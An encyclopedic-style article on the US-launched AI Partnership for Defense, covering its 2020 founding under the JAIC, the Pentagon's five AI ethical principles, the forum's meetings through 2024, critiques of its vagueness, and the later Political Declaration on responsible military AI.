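# The AI Partnership for Defense: a US-led forum of allied militaries on responsible AI

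## How the Partnership was founded in 2020

The AI Partnership for Defense (the Partnership) is a recurring forum where defence ministries and armed forces from sixteen countries compare how they adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, launched it in September 2020 with thirteen countries, including the United States. Participation is voluntary and not based on a treaty.

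### The JAIC and its ethical principles

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in June 2018, started the Partnership. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2019), told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the JAIC was meant to get usable AI to the armed services quickly, while other parts of the Pentagon looked after long-term research. Its early projects were fairly prosaic, such as predicting when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance and helping federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes. It was also supposed to coordinate every Pentagon AI project above $15 million a year, though it had no control over how the services ran or funded them. Its budget tripled from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $268 million in 2020, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC Taking Ethical AI Mission Overseas, DoD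 CIO Says*. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which also took over the Partnership.

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five AI Ethical Principles and gave the JAIC a second job, more relevant to the Partnership, as the focal point for putting them into practice. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had spent 15 months developing the principles, which apply both in and out of combat, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

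The official wording in JAIC's *A Closer Look* is abstract. Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gives the concrete example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets.

- Responsible: the people who develop, deploy and use the software exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for it. An officer cannot pass the blame for a bad strike to the program.
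- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, such as a tendency to flag one kind of civilian vehicle because the training images were lopsided.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their role, and auditors can inspect the methods, data sources and design documents.
- Reliable: the software has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses for as long as it is in service. Good results over desert would not license its use over a city.
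- Governable: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

None of the five principles includes a threshold, such as a figure for tolerable bias, or a rule for when a human must approve a decision, so most of the difficulty is left to whoever has to apply them. The work of applying them had only just started by September 2020. The Pentagon had begun writing the principles into its requests for proposals from companies in May, and a first class of staff had finished a "Responsible AI Champions" course in July.

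### Interoperability, technical and legal

American officials hoped that talking about principles would eventually make it easier for allied forces to fight together. The military calls this interoperability, which NATO's *Interoperability* defines as the ability of allies to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently towards their objectives. This doesn't require identical equipment. Two armies can fly different drones if the drones' data can pass between their systems (the technical side), their procedures fit together (the procedural side) and their crews share a vocabulary and some training (the human side). NATO treats information as a further element that spans all three.

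In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that AI makes it harder for allies to share burdens and connect their forces because of the data and resources it requires. He also argued that AI speeds up combat, which strains decision-making among several governments. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026) gives a practical reason to start early, warning that adding interoperability to a finished system is slower, costlier and often less effective than designing for it.

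Legal interoperability is a narrower idea that critics of the Partnership soon took up. Members of a coalition often have different legal obligations, or read the same obligation differently. David Goddard, a barrister in the Royal Navy, uses the term for managing those differences effectively. The differences can be large. For example, the United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that have not joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains most of the treaty rules on how states may fight one another. Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024) describes a difference that directly affects targeting. The United States counts "war-sustaining" objects as lawful targets, including the oil assets that financed the Islamic State, whereas the mainstream reading requires a closer link to military action. A shared program that recommended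 targets on the American reading could therefore propose an oil depot that an ally's officers believe they cannot lawfully attack.

NATO has operated with such differences for decades. Steven Hill, who had recently left his post as the alliance's legal adviser, explained in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that NATO expects each state to meet its own legal obligations and does not insist on a single body of law for all.

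### The first meeting

The forum grew out of smaller conversations between the JAIC and friendly defence ministries. Stephanie Culberson, the JAIC's head of international AI policy, noticed that they were all struggling to expand AI projects beyond a small scale, train staff, and overcome cultures that resisted new technology. She recalled in Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021) that she had wondered why the countries most serious about military AI did not work on these problems together.

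The Partnership met online on 15 and 16 September 2020. About 100 officials took part, about 20 of them American, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. On the first day they discussed ethical principles and military uses of AI. On the second they discussed how to build such principles into a ministry's process for developing and delivering AI systems.

Six of the twelve visiting delegations came from NATO members: Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway. Australia, Japan and South Korea had defence treaties with the United States outside NATO. Finland, Israel and Sweden cooperated closely with the United States but had no mutual-defence pact with it. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO. Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, told Breaking Defense that to his knowledge nobody had brought these countries together as one group before.

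What happened in the sessions is harder to establish. Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's AI ethics team, told Jon Harper, in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold*, that some delegations already had AI principles while others were still writing them, and that the delegations agreed on putting democratic values at the centre of how militaries design and use AI. Culberson said that the Partnership's meetings were looser than the usual talks with foreign militaries, with roundtables, case studies and short TED-style presentations. Both worked for the host, so their accounts of how well the sessions went carry limited weight. Patel's question about whether the countries could agree on specific tools or processes for developing AI is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that they had not yet done so in September.

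### What the founders wanted

The delegations issued a joint statement with three aims that a discussion forum could plausibly achieve: to help put AI ethics into practice, to establish frameworks for cooperation, and to coordinate their messaging on AI policy.

American officials hoped the Partnership would expand its membership and its work. In a speech the week before the meeting, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he expected more countries to join within a year and the members to create tools for sharing data and developing systems together. The JAIC repeated those hopes when it announced the first meeting. Beall wanted three meetings a year and more members, drawn from the "40 to 50" friendly countries his office had been in touch with. His personal goal was a framework for pooling data and working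 together on powerful algorithms. Pooling is attractive because AI systems learn from examples, and a small armed force may not have enough of its own.

Culberson was more cautious. By February 2021 she was saying that the Partnership was not working on joint development. Its task was to get each member "AI-ready", which for her began with keeping data. She asked, in a tone that implied the answer was no, whether the United States would still have everything it had collected in Afghanistan over the previous 20 years if it went to war there again. She thought the members might consider building a shared tool for aggregating data in a few years. Since Culberson was the official organising the forum, her account is probably the better guide to what it was set up to do, and Esper's is better read as a description of where the Pentagon hoped it would lead.

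Officials also gave different impressions of whether the Partnership was directed against anyone. "It's not about countering anybody," said Beall, who added that he would welcome it if America's competitors adopted responsible AI, although he did not expect China or Russia to join any time soon. Esper spent much of his speech on the two "near-peer rivals", citing Russia's use of drones and cyberattacks in Ukraine, China's sale of autonomous drones, and what he called a surveillance state under construction in Beijing. He then introduced the Partnership as part of an effort to shape international norms.

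Press coverage reflected the speech as a whole. Defense One's *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* opened by presenting the Partnership as a way to compete better with China and Russia. *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield* (Garamone, 2020), from the Pentagon's own news service, began with the return of great power competition and the race to develop AI. By May 2021 the JAIC was also citing "an era of great power competition" as a reason for allies to align their AI efforts.

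These accounts can be reconciled. Beall was describing the agenda, and the published outline of the first meeting included nothing about China or Russia, while Esper was explaining why the Pentagon cared. That motive predated 2020. Shanahan had told the Senate a year and a half earlier that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages, and that the United States and its allies had to adopt AI to keep their position. Still, the choice of words may have mattered to the other twelve governments, because attending a seminar on ethics commits a country to much less than joining a bloc does. Culberson seems to have been aware of this, as she did not want the forum to be "just" the United States "projecting", which she thought people often expected of such meetings.

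### Trabucco's three objections

Lena Trabucco, then a research assistant at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, wrote the most careful early criticism of the Partnership. In *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, an October 2020 commentary for the international law blog Opinio Juris, she called the Partnership necessary and welcome but expected problems in three areas.

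The first was legal interoperability. Trabucco pointed out that over half of the members were European, and that the European Union was deliberately setting its approach to AI and data apart from those of the United States and China. Because public and private bodies in Europe have to follow European data rules, sharing data with the Pentagon might face legal obstacles and require special agreements.

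This point about EU data protection law is weaker than it looks, because the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's main privacy law, does not cover activities outside the scope of Union law. GDPR.eu's *Recital 16 Not applicable to activities regarding national and common security* gives national security as the example. Britain, which had left the Union in January 2020, has a similar exemption in its Data Protection Act. *Part 2 General processing* (2018) lifts many of the usual duties where national security or defence purposes require it, but not the basic duty to process data lawfully. The European Commission also left military AI out of its 2020 White Paper on AI.

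But an exemption from privacy law removes only one obstacle. It doesn't give anyone a right to share data, and it may not help much with data that a private company collected for ordinary commercial purposes. Hill, writing in the same year as Trabucco, found no agreed transatlantic approach to who owns data, who may use it and on what conditions. He thought allies would need new sharing arrangements because the existing ones were mostly confined to law enforcement. So Trabucco was right to expect legal difficulties, even if she looked for them partly in the wrong statute. Legal differences would matter little while the Partnership only compared policies, but they would become a pressing problem once members tried to exchange data, as Esper and Beall hoped they would.

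Trabucco's second worry was the absence of Germany and the Netherlands. She read Germany's absence as a sign that Washington had not worked out how to win over hesitant Europeans. France was keen to build AI into its armed forces, while Germany preferred to stress the technology's economic and social uses. The Partnership would have to deal with that split if it was to offset Chinese and Russian military AI as intended.

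The factual part of this was soon out of date, since Germany and the Netherlands both joined in May 2021. Even in 2020 it was a lot to infer from one guest list. Accounts differ on what distinguished the first group. Breaking Defense reported that it consisted of the countries most enthusiastic about the JAIC's outreach, while Trabucco understood from the JAIC that they were the ones furthest along in developing AI. The members had still not settled formal admission standards in February 2021. Germany and the Netherlands had also already worked with Finland, Estonia and France on a 2019 discussion paper on AI in defence, which Hill cites. France and Germany did disagree, but German participation would not by itself resolve that.

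Trabucco's last objection, that the Partnership had no strategy beyond its members' shared values, has held up best. She cited Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, who had told Defense One that China had a clear vision of AI and was exporting it, and that the United States could not compete without a compelling alternative that involved its friends. Trabucco conceded that vagueness gave a new forum room to adapt, but she thought it would eventually need something more concrete.

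There is a reasonable case for this vagueness. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a 2021 study for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Zoe Stanley-Lockman argued that the Partnership deserved attention because nobody had formally negotiated it. That allowed it to include countries such as Finland, Israel and Sweden, which were then outside the main American alliances, and Japan and South Korea, which had little part in existing agreements on defence science. A firm strategy would also have forced a choice between Beall's open forum and Esper's competition with rivals, and some governments might have found the competition harder to join. The drawback is that outsiders can judge almost nothing about the Partnership's success from its shared values. Culberson did offer one measure, saying that within two years she wanted the Partnership to have a way of assessing whether its members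 were ready for AI.

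## What the meetings of 2021 to 2024 worked on

The Partnership met eight more times between January 2021 and April 2024. Culberson told Defense News that the members had decided to talk about "building blocks" that are huge undertakings for any defence ministry. Her example was handling data, which she said they mostly did "not very well". Later meetings covered staff, rules and purchasing. Almost all public information about the meetings comes from the organisers' announcements, which are usually about a page long.

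| Meeting | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | January 2021 | JAIC | AI-ready data |
| Third | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce |
| Fourth | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | Governance |
| Fifth | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada's defence department and armed forces | Partnerships with industry and academia |
| Sixth | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seventh | 7–8 June 2023 | CDAO and Norway's Ministry of Defence | Data quality |
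| Eighth | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | Unknown | Possibly command and control |
| Ninth | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships |

The sixth and eighth meetings seem to have no public record. The list of posts on the CDAO website includes the fifth, seventh and ninth meetings but not these two. It also omits the third and fourth, which the JAIC did announce, so posts about the sixth and eighth may once have existed.

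The eighth meeting may have been about command and control, the military term for how commanders direct their forces and get information back from them. The best clue is a change in the organisers' lists of past topics. In June 2023 the CDAO listed AI ethics, data readiness, AI partnerships and human capital, and by April 2024 the list from the CDAO (2024) also included command and control. The topic would have suited the office's work at the time, as its head, Craig Martell (2024), told a House subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that the CDAO had created a team to improve the data and decision tools available to commanders. But these lists are incomplete. The 2023 list left out governance, the theme of the whole fourth meeting, so it may also have left out the sixth meeting's topic, which could have been command and control.

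### How the meetings ran

Every meeting with known dates lasted two days. The meetings were all held online until October 2024, when the delegations met in person for the first time at the tenth, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). Hosting one of the earlier meetings therefore probably meant mainly planning it. Britain was the first country outside the United States to host a meeting, and Culberson praised the agenda its team had developed.

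Besides the usual presentations, case studies and roundtables, the January 2021 and March 2022 meetings included "scenario analyses", in which delegations looked for the main obstacles in a given situation and proposed solutions. A JAIC spokesman said the January scenarios covered data problems "from the back office to the front lines", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation*. The organisers have not published any of the scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether they were demanding exercises or just prompts for conversation.

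The second meeting focused on AI-ready data, which is data accessible, labelled and documented well enough to train or run an AI system. A navy might have years of camera footage but be unable to use it because nobody recorded what it shows. The delegations discussed both large and small datasets, which was presumably useful for the smaller armed forces in the group.

In May 2021 the partners turned to how to recruit, train and keep staff who can work with AI, and what leaders can do to change an organisation's habits. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021) lists these topics but gives no examples of what any country had tried.

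The October 2021 meeting dealt with governance, the internal rules and checks that determine which AI projects go ahead and on what conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021) describes the problem as providing assurance while enabling innovation, and mentions standards, regulation and risk management frameworks as possible means. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had succeeded Shanahan as the JAIC's director, did not expect the meeting to produce a common system. He said in the JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* that there was "not one size fits all", and that the value lay in hearing how other countries approached governance and then applying it to America's own solution.

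The fifth meeting was about partnerships outside government. Groen argued, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022), that companies, universities and civil society were driving most of the progress in AI, so defence ministries needed to work with people beyond their traditional suppliers. Delegations compared how to set up such partnerships and protect them from adversaries.

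The seventh and ninth meetings partly returned to old subjects. In June 2023 the members discussed data again, this time its quality. The sessions covered labelling and two ways of organising data across a large institution. In a "data fabric", a common layer of software connects data held in separate systems. In a "data mesh", each unit looks after the data it produces and shares it with the others under common rules. Martell said that trouble acquiring and preparing good data often frustrated efforts to benefit from AI. In April 2024 the delegations discussed partnerships again, together with acquisition, the military term for buying and developing equipment. These subjects are narrower than those of 2021, which may reflect progress, but the repetition also suggests that the members had not solved the basic problems.

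Meetings also became less frequent. Culberson had expected three a year, and the Partnership held three in 2021, but from March 2022 to April 2024 it met about once every six months.

### Sixteen members and a new office

Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, bringing the total to sixteen. The founding members don't seem to have published the admission standards that were still undecided in February, if they ever settled them. Singapore was the most unusual addition, since it is neither in NATO nor a treaty ally of the United States. But the JAIC already had a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, according to Stanley-Lockman's study for CSET.

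The enlargement fulfilled Esper's prediction that more countries would join within a year. The CDAO (2025) still counted sixteen members in June 2025, so Beall's list of 40 to 50 friendly countries had yielded three new members in nearly five years.

The other big change came in February 2022, when the US deputy defence secretary created the CDAO by combining the JAIC with the Pentagon's chief data officer, its Defense Digital Service and the office behind Advana, a data analytics platform. Some CDAO announcements date its founding to June 2022, when it reached full operating capability. The fifth meeting, in March 2022, still took place under the JAIC's name. The CDAO was in charge by the seventh, so the undocumented sixth meeting fell during or shortly after the reorganisation.

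The JAIC had presented the forum as a place to discuss adopting "AI-enabled capabilities". The new office, the CDAO, spoke of "data and AI transformation", which makes sense for an organisation that had absorbed the chief data officer. The phrase "great power competition" appears in the announcements of May and October 2021 but not in those of March 2022, June 2023 or April 2024. This is weak evidence of a change of policy, because the JAIC had already dropped the phrase before the CDAO took over, and the omission may simply reflect who was writing the press releases.

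### What a forum can do for interoperability

The organisers usually justified this work as preparation for fighting together. Culberson worried that each ministry would build its systems in isolation, and that the allies would discover in the next war or relief operation that "nothing is interoperable". In May 2021 she said avoiding this required organisational reform, new policies, shared infrastructure and a common ethical framework as well as technical work.

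To see how much of this a discussion forum can do, suppose two member navies want to share a model that recognises ships in camera footage. The first navy labels its training images by type of vessel, such as "trawler" or "tanker", while the second labels them "civilian", "military" or "unknown". The first tests its models in daylight on the open sea. The second also requires tests at night and close to a busy coast, and its national law prevents it from sharing some of its footage.

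A forum can help a lot with the labels. The two navies can find out that their categories don't match, compare the instructions they give their labellers, and decide to record both the type and the status of each ship in future. They can do this without sharing secret footage, and it takes much less work before each side has labelled a million images.

Testing is harder. Delegations can explain their requirements to each other, which matters because testers can only validate a deep-learning system (one built on large neural networks) for the conditions in which they assess it, as Stanley-Lockman points out. A model that works well on the open sea may fail among fishing boats near a harbour. She suggests that military standards could require developers to document details such as the lighting in their training images, or whether a system is suitable for choppy coastal waters. A forum could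 discuss what to put in such a standard, but the navies would need a more formal commitment to rely on each other's test results.

Members may also need a formal agreement to use each other's test sites. The United States has test and evaluation agreements that let it and a partner use each other's facilities for a fee, without pooling their budgets. According to Stanley-Lockman's list, ten of the other fifteen members had a bilateral agreement of this kind in 2021. Estonia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea did not, so they had fewer ways to act on what the Partnership discussed.

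Talking helps least with the legal restriction. Lawyers from the two navies can explain what each may share, which at least avoids surprises, but only the governments can authorise a transfer or change the law. Some technical methods can reduce the problem. In federated learning, each navy would train the model on its own footage and share only the resulting changes to the model. The navies could also train it partly on synthetic images. Stanley-Lockman recommends research on both methods because they could make data exchange less politically sensitive. Even then, the two governments would have to agree on who owned the finished model and whether anyone could extract secrets from it.

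From what is public, the Partnership mostly did the easier of these two kinds of work. Stanley-Lockman found that its first three meetings dealt more with interoperability in policies and processes than with technical measures for exchanging data or transferring technology. Little in the later announcements suggests that this changed.

### How outsiders rated it

The most frequently quoted endorsement came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by Congress to advise on AI. In *AI and Warfare*, the summary of its 2021 final report, the commission recommended fostering the Partnership "as a critical vehicle to further AI defense and security cooperation". It worried that if some allies adopted AI much faster than others, their forces would struggle to operate together and their alliances would become less cohesive.

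This was a recommendation about the forum's potential and is little evidence of its results. The Partnership had met only twice, and the commission's footnote on it cites the founding joint statement and a JAIC announcement. The commission also listed the Partnership alongside three other proposals: more AI work among the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), support for NATO's efforts on standards and exercises, and a new technology partnership linking European and Indo-Pacific allies. The organisers nevertheless cited the commission's support in October 2021, March 2022 and June 2023. In June 2023 the CDAO wrote that the commission had "described" the Partnership as a critical vehicle, which makes a suggestion for the future sound like a finding.

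Stanley-Lockman's assessment is more useful because she compares the Partnership with the alternatives. She treats NATO and the Five Eyes as the main institutions for military AI cooperation, and the Partnership as a newer and lesser one. NATO has an office that writes military standards, and its agreements already cover matters such as image formats and data links. She adds that getting countries to implement these standards is harder than getting them to agree, so NATO's standards office and agreements don't guarantee results either.

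The Five Eyes had gone furthest in practical cooperation. At a 2018 exercise in Australia, more than 100 of their engineers worked on and tested software intended to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. The software included components from four of the five countries. The Five Eyes had also shared data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analysing drone footage with AI. Nothing comparable is on record for the Partnership, but it had the advantage of a broader membership. Stanley-Lockman thought it was especially well placed to align the policies of this wider group and expected it to take up more concrete topics as it developed.

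### What came out of the meetings

None of the available announcements from 2021 to 2024 mentions a standard, a data-sharing framework or a joint project that the Partnership produced. The CDAO wrote in both 2023 and 2024 that the forum had "fostered increased data, analytics, and AI collaboration", without giving an example. Culberson had wanted a way to assess members' readiness for AI within two years, or by early 2023. If the members developed one, the organisers did not mention it in June 2023 or April 2024.

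Some results could be confidential, and ministries may have changed their practices because of something they heard without telling anyone. But Martell's testimony to Congress, less than three weeks before the ninth meeting, never mentioned the Partnership, though it covered CDAO achievements ranging from object-recognition software on a Reaper drone to dashboards for tracking the department's performance. When he discussed working with other countries, he described a series of experiments in sharing and combining operational data, which the CDAO ran every quarter with American commands and Five Eyes partners. Such testimony is partly a case for funding, so it favours things the office has built. Still, it suggests that the CDAO was doing its practical data work with allies outside the Partnership.

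The Partnership's influence may also show in its members' own strategies, and three of the countries that hosted or co-hosted meetings have published one. In its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to keep engaging actively in the Partnership on ethics, terminology, trusted AI and skills. That is good evidence that Britain valued the forum, although the strategy doesn't attribute any particular policy to it.

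Norway's case is more ambiguous. It published its strategy in October 2023, according to nordics.info's *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, four months after co-hosting the seventh meeting. The defence minister, Bjørn Arild Gram, opened that meeting with Martell and also signed the strategy's foreword. But the section on international cooperation in Forsvarsdepartementet's *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren* prioritises NATO and close allies, along with EU initiatives and Nordic defence cooperation, and does not name the Partnership.

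Some of the strategy does resemble the Partnership's agenda. The strategy's first two ambitions are to write a data policy and to try to capture all the valuable data that the defence sector produces, which closely matches what Culberson had been urging since 2021. It also adapts a diagram of degrees of human control from the British strategy. The forum was supposed to encourage this kind of borrowing, but Norwegian officials could have found the diagram in a public document, and most militaries interested in AI had concluded by then that they needed better data.

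Canada gives the forum even less credit. *Line of Effort 5*, the partnerships chapter of the Department of National Defence's 2024 AI strategy, calls for closer work with the Five Eyes, their joint defence research programme and NATO. It doesn't mention the Partnership, even though Canada had hosted a meeting on the same theme two years earlier. The full strategy, *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), does cite the JAIC and its British and Australian counterparts as models for a new Canadian AI centre. Canada was evidently learning from other members, but it expected to develop standards for interoperability and responsible use with the Five Eyes and NATO.

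### Singapore's bilateral agreements

Members that wanted something more specific could make their own arrangements. France and Singapore set up a joint AI laboratory. Singapore's defence ministry announced it, naming France's national research agency and the National University of Singapore as participants (MINDEF, 2023). The Partnership's founders had hoped for joint projects of this sort, but the two countries organised this one between themselves.

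In July 2024 the United States and Singapore signed a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI. The signatories were Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell at the CDAO, and Brigadier-General Yew Chee Leung, Singapore's deputy secretary for technology. MINDEF's *Singapore and the US Reaffirm Excellent and Long-standing Bilateral Defence Relations* (2024) lists responsible AI, quality data and talent management as the main areas of collaboration. The Partnership had already held meetings on all three.

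The bilateral document went little further than the Partnership. According to the Pentagon's release, carried by the distributor Public (2024), it allows the two ministries to "discuss approaches and exchange best practices", which is also how the organisers describe the Partnership. The release doesn't mention any commitment to exchange datasets or build a system together. A separate memorandum on defence innovation, signed that May, had a more practical aim. *U.S., Singapore Cooperate on Data Analytics, Artificial Intelligence* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said it would help both countries obtain advanced technology quickly. The two governments had defence agreements going back to 2005 and still began their AI cooperation by discussing approaches and practices, so it is not very surprising that the sixteen governments in the Partnership had got no further.

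The Partnership may have contributed to the statement of intent. According to the Pentagon's release, the statement will promote "values-based global leadership" on responsible AI, a phrase that also appears in the Partnership's founding statement of 2020. But neither government mentioned the Partnership when announcing the signing, and the Pentagon's AI officials may simply have liked to use the phrase.

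## Responsible AI and the Political Declaration

The Partnership's founders relied on shared values to hold the group together, but a year after the first meeting few members had turned those values into military policy. Stanley-Lockman found in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), another CSET study, that the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. According to Patel, some delegations already had AI principles in 2020, but Stanley-Lockman's finding suggests these were civilian principles or drafts.

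### How far the allies agreed

Stanley-Lockman compared the American approach with those of six allies, all among America's fifteen partners in the forum. France and Australia had published fairly detailed views, though Australia's were not official policy. Britain and Canada had parts of an approach, and Germany and the Netherlands had published little. She left out Japan and South Korea because they had published nothing to compare.

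All six agreed that military AI must comply with existing law and that people must remain responsible for decisions. These commitments are quite general, and it is hard to imagine a democracy rejecting them. Stanley-Lockman found fewer differences than similarities, but some of the differences could cause trouble in a joint project.

France's military strategy calls for "controlled AI", which includes being able to audit an important system and trace where its data came from. The strategy ties this to national sovereignty and criticises a "stranglehold on AI exerted by China and the United States". France wanted to depend less on both countries, one of which hosted the Partnership. Even an accurate targeting model from an American company might therefore fail to meet France's requirements if French officials could not establish their rights to the data behind it.

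Australian defence researchers proposed borrowing "contestability" from the country's civilian AI principles. Under this principle, people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or output. For example, an officer passed over for promotion on a program's recommendation might be able to challenge it. Stanley-Lockman advised the United States to find out whether joint projects with Australia could face such challenges. Canada goes further in applying civilian rules, since its defence department has to follow the government's directive on automated decisions. The United States had much less civilian digital law when the Pentagon developed its principles.

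Allies also differ in how they view danger to soldiers. French army doctrine holds that a soldier may inflict death "at the risk of his life", and some senior French officers have asked whether fighting from a safe distance still meets that condition. Stanley-Lockman thought this difference could strain a coalition. If one ally mostly sends AI-enabled support while another sends infantry, the second may feel it is carrying more than its share of the risk.

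*Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 article in The National Interest, makes a broader version of this argument. Coalition members often discover only after fighting begins that they disagree about policy and strategy, and domestic politics then limits what each will contribute. AI adds to the problem because one country's system may pass its results to another country's analysts, who work under different rules. The article credits the Partnership with moving from general conversation to scenarios, but argues that principles and technical standards are not enough. It recommends that allies agree on a shared glossary and test AI systems under conditions resembling a coalition operation.

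Neither author gives an example of a coalition that split over AI, so this remains a forecast, though a plausible one given how often coalitions have split over other things. A fair test of the Partnership would therefore be whether members discover their disagreements in meetings before they begin an operation.

### The Reston meeting and the Responsible AI Toolkit

The tenth meeting, on 28 October 2024, came closest to that kind of work. The delegations met at a hotel in Reston, Virginia, on the first day of the CDAO's three-day Responsible AI in Defense Forum. The whole meeting was about responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for putting its ethical principles into practice. It included panel discussions and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an invented situation. The CDAO wrote that the confidential setting encouraged candid discussion. This is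 plausible, but the CDAO is the only source for it and did not describe the exercises or any disagreement they exposed.

The wider forum, which was also invitation-only, included a demonstration of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). The Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023, is a voluntary online guide that takes a project team through an assessment called SHIELD, an acronym of its six stages.

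For the ship-recognition model that two navies wanted to share, the team would first set out which laws and principles apply and what could go wrong, such as the software mistaking fishing boats for patrol craft. It would then set a test for that risk, perhaps a maximum error rate on images of crowded harbours. Next it would look for ways to improve the system and evaluate whether it had met its targets. The team would log its decisions so that others could audit them, and keep monitoring the model once it was in service.

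The principles set no thresholds, and the Toolkit mostly leaves each team to write its own. This makes the principles much easier to apply, but two teams, or two allies, using the same Toolkit could still choose very different error rates for the same kind of software.

Australia had been doing similar work since 2020. Its defence researchers produced a checklist, a risk matrix and, for the riskiest projects, a formal plan in which the contractor shows how it will deal with legal and ethical problems. The plan links identifying a risk to checking that the contractor has dealt with it, which Stanley-Lockman considered one of the most concrete practices any ally had developed. The Americans could therefore learn from allies at such a meeting as well as demonstrate their own work. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, told the forum that allies and partners were already using the Pentagon's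 guidelines and toolkits, though DefenseScoop's report of the speech does not name any of them.

Radha Plumb, the head of the CDAO, opened the Partnership's meeting by calling it a practical way to realise the promise of AI "consistent with our values". Plumb argued that adopting AI rapidly and adopting it responsibly do not conflict. This is often true, because officers are unlikely to rely on software they distrust, and a fault is usually cheaper to fix before a system enters service. But the two can conflict in a particular case, because three more months of testing at night would delay the navy's use of the model by that long.

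Plumb also called for the Partnership to admit more countries.

### What the Political Declaration commits countries to

By then a much larger group of countries supported a different US initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department's arms control bureau issued the first version on 16 February 2023, according to *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The United States launched it in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began.

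No other government publicly signed that version, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). In November, the United States presented a revised text without the original's provisions on nuclear weapons. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides the United States.

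The revised Declaration contains ten measures. Several, including those on auditable methods, well-defined uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, closely follow the Pentagon's five principles. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks trace the measure on bias to the "equitable" principle.

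Other measures go beyond the five principles. States should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse would have serious consequences. States should also train people who use AI or approve its use to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

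The measures apply to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Endorsers also promise to publicize their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. The auditing measure requires only that a state's own defence staff be able to inspect its systems, so endorsers don't have to open them to outsiders.

None of this is legally binding. The Declaration adds no obligations under international law and changes none of the existing ones.

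The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024, three weeks before the Partnership's ninth meeting. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. They planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. In October Hicks said almost 60 states had endorsed the Declaration.

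### Is it too vague and too voluntary?

Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, dismissed the March meeting as "basically a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations". The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* quotes him as saying that it was about sharing information rather than making policy, and that the countries with the most worrying military AI were absent. China, Russia and India had not endorsed the Declaration.

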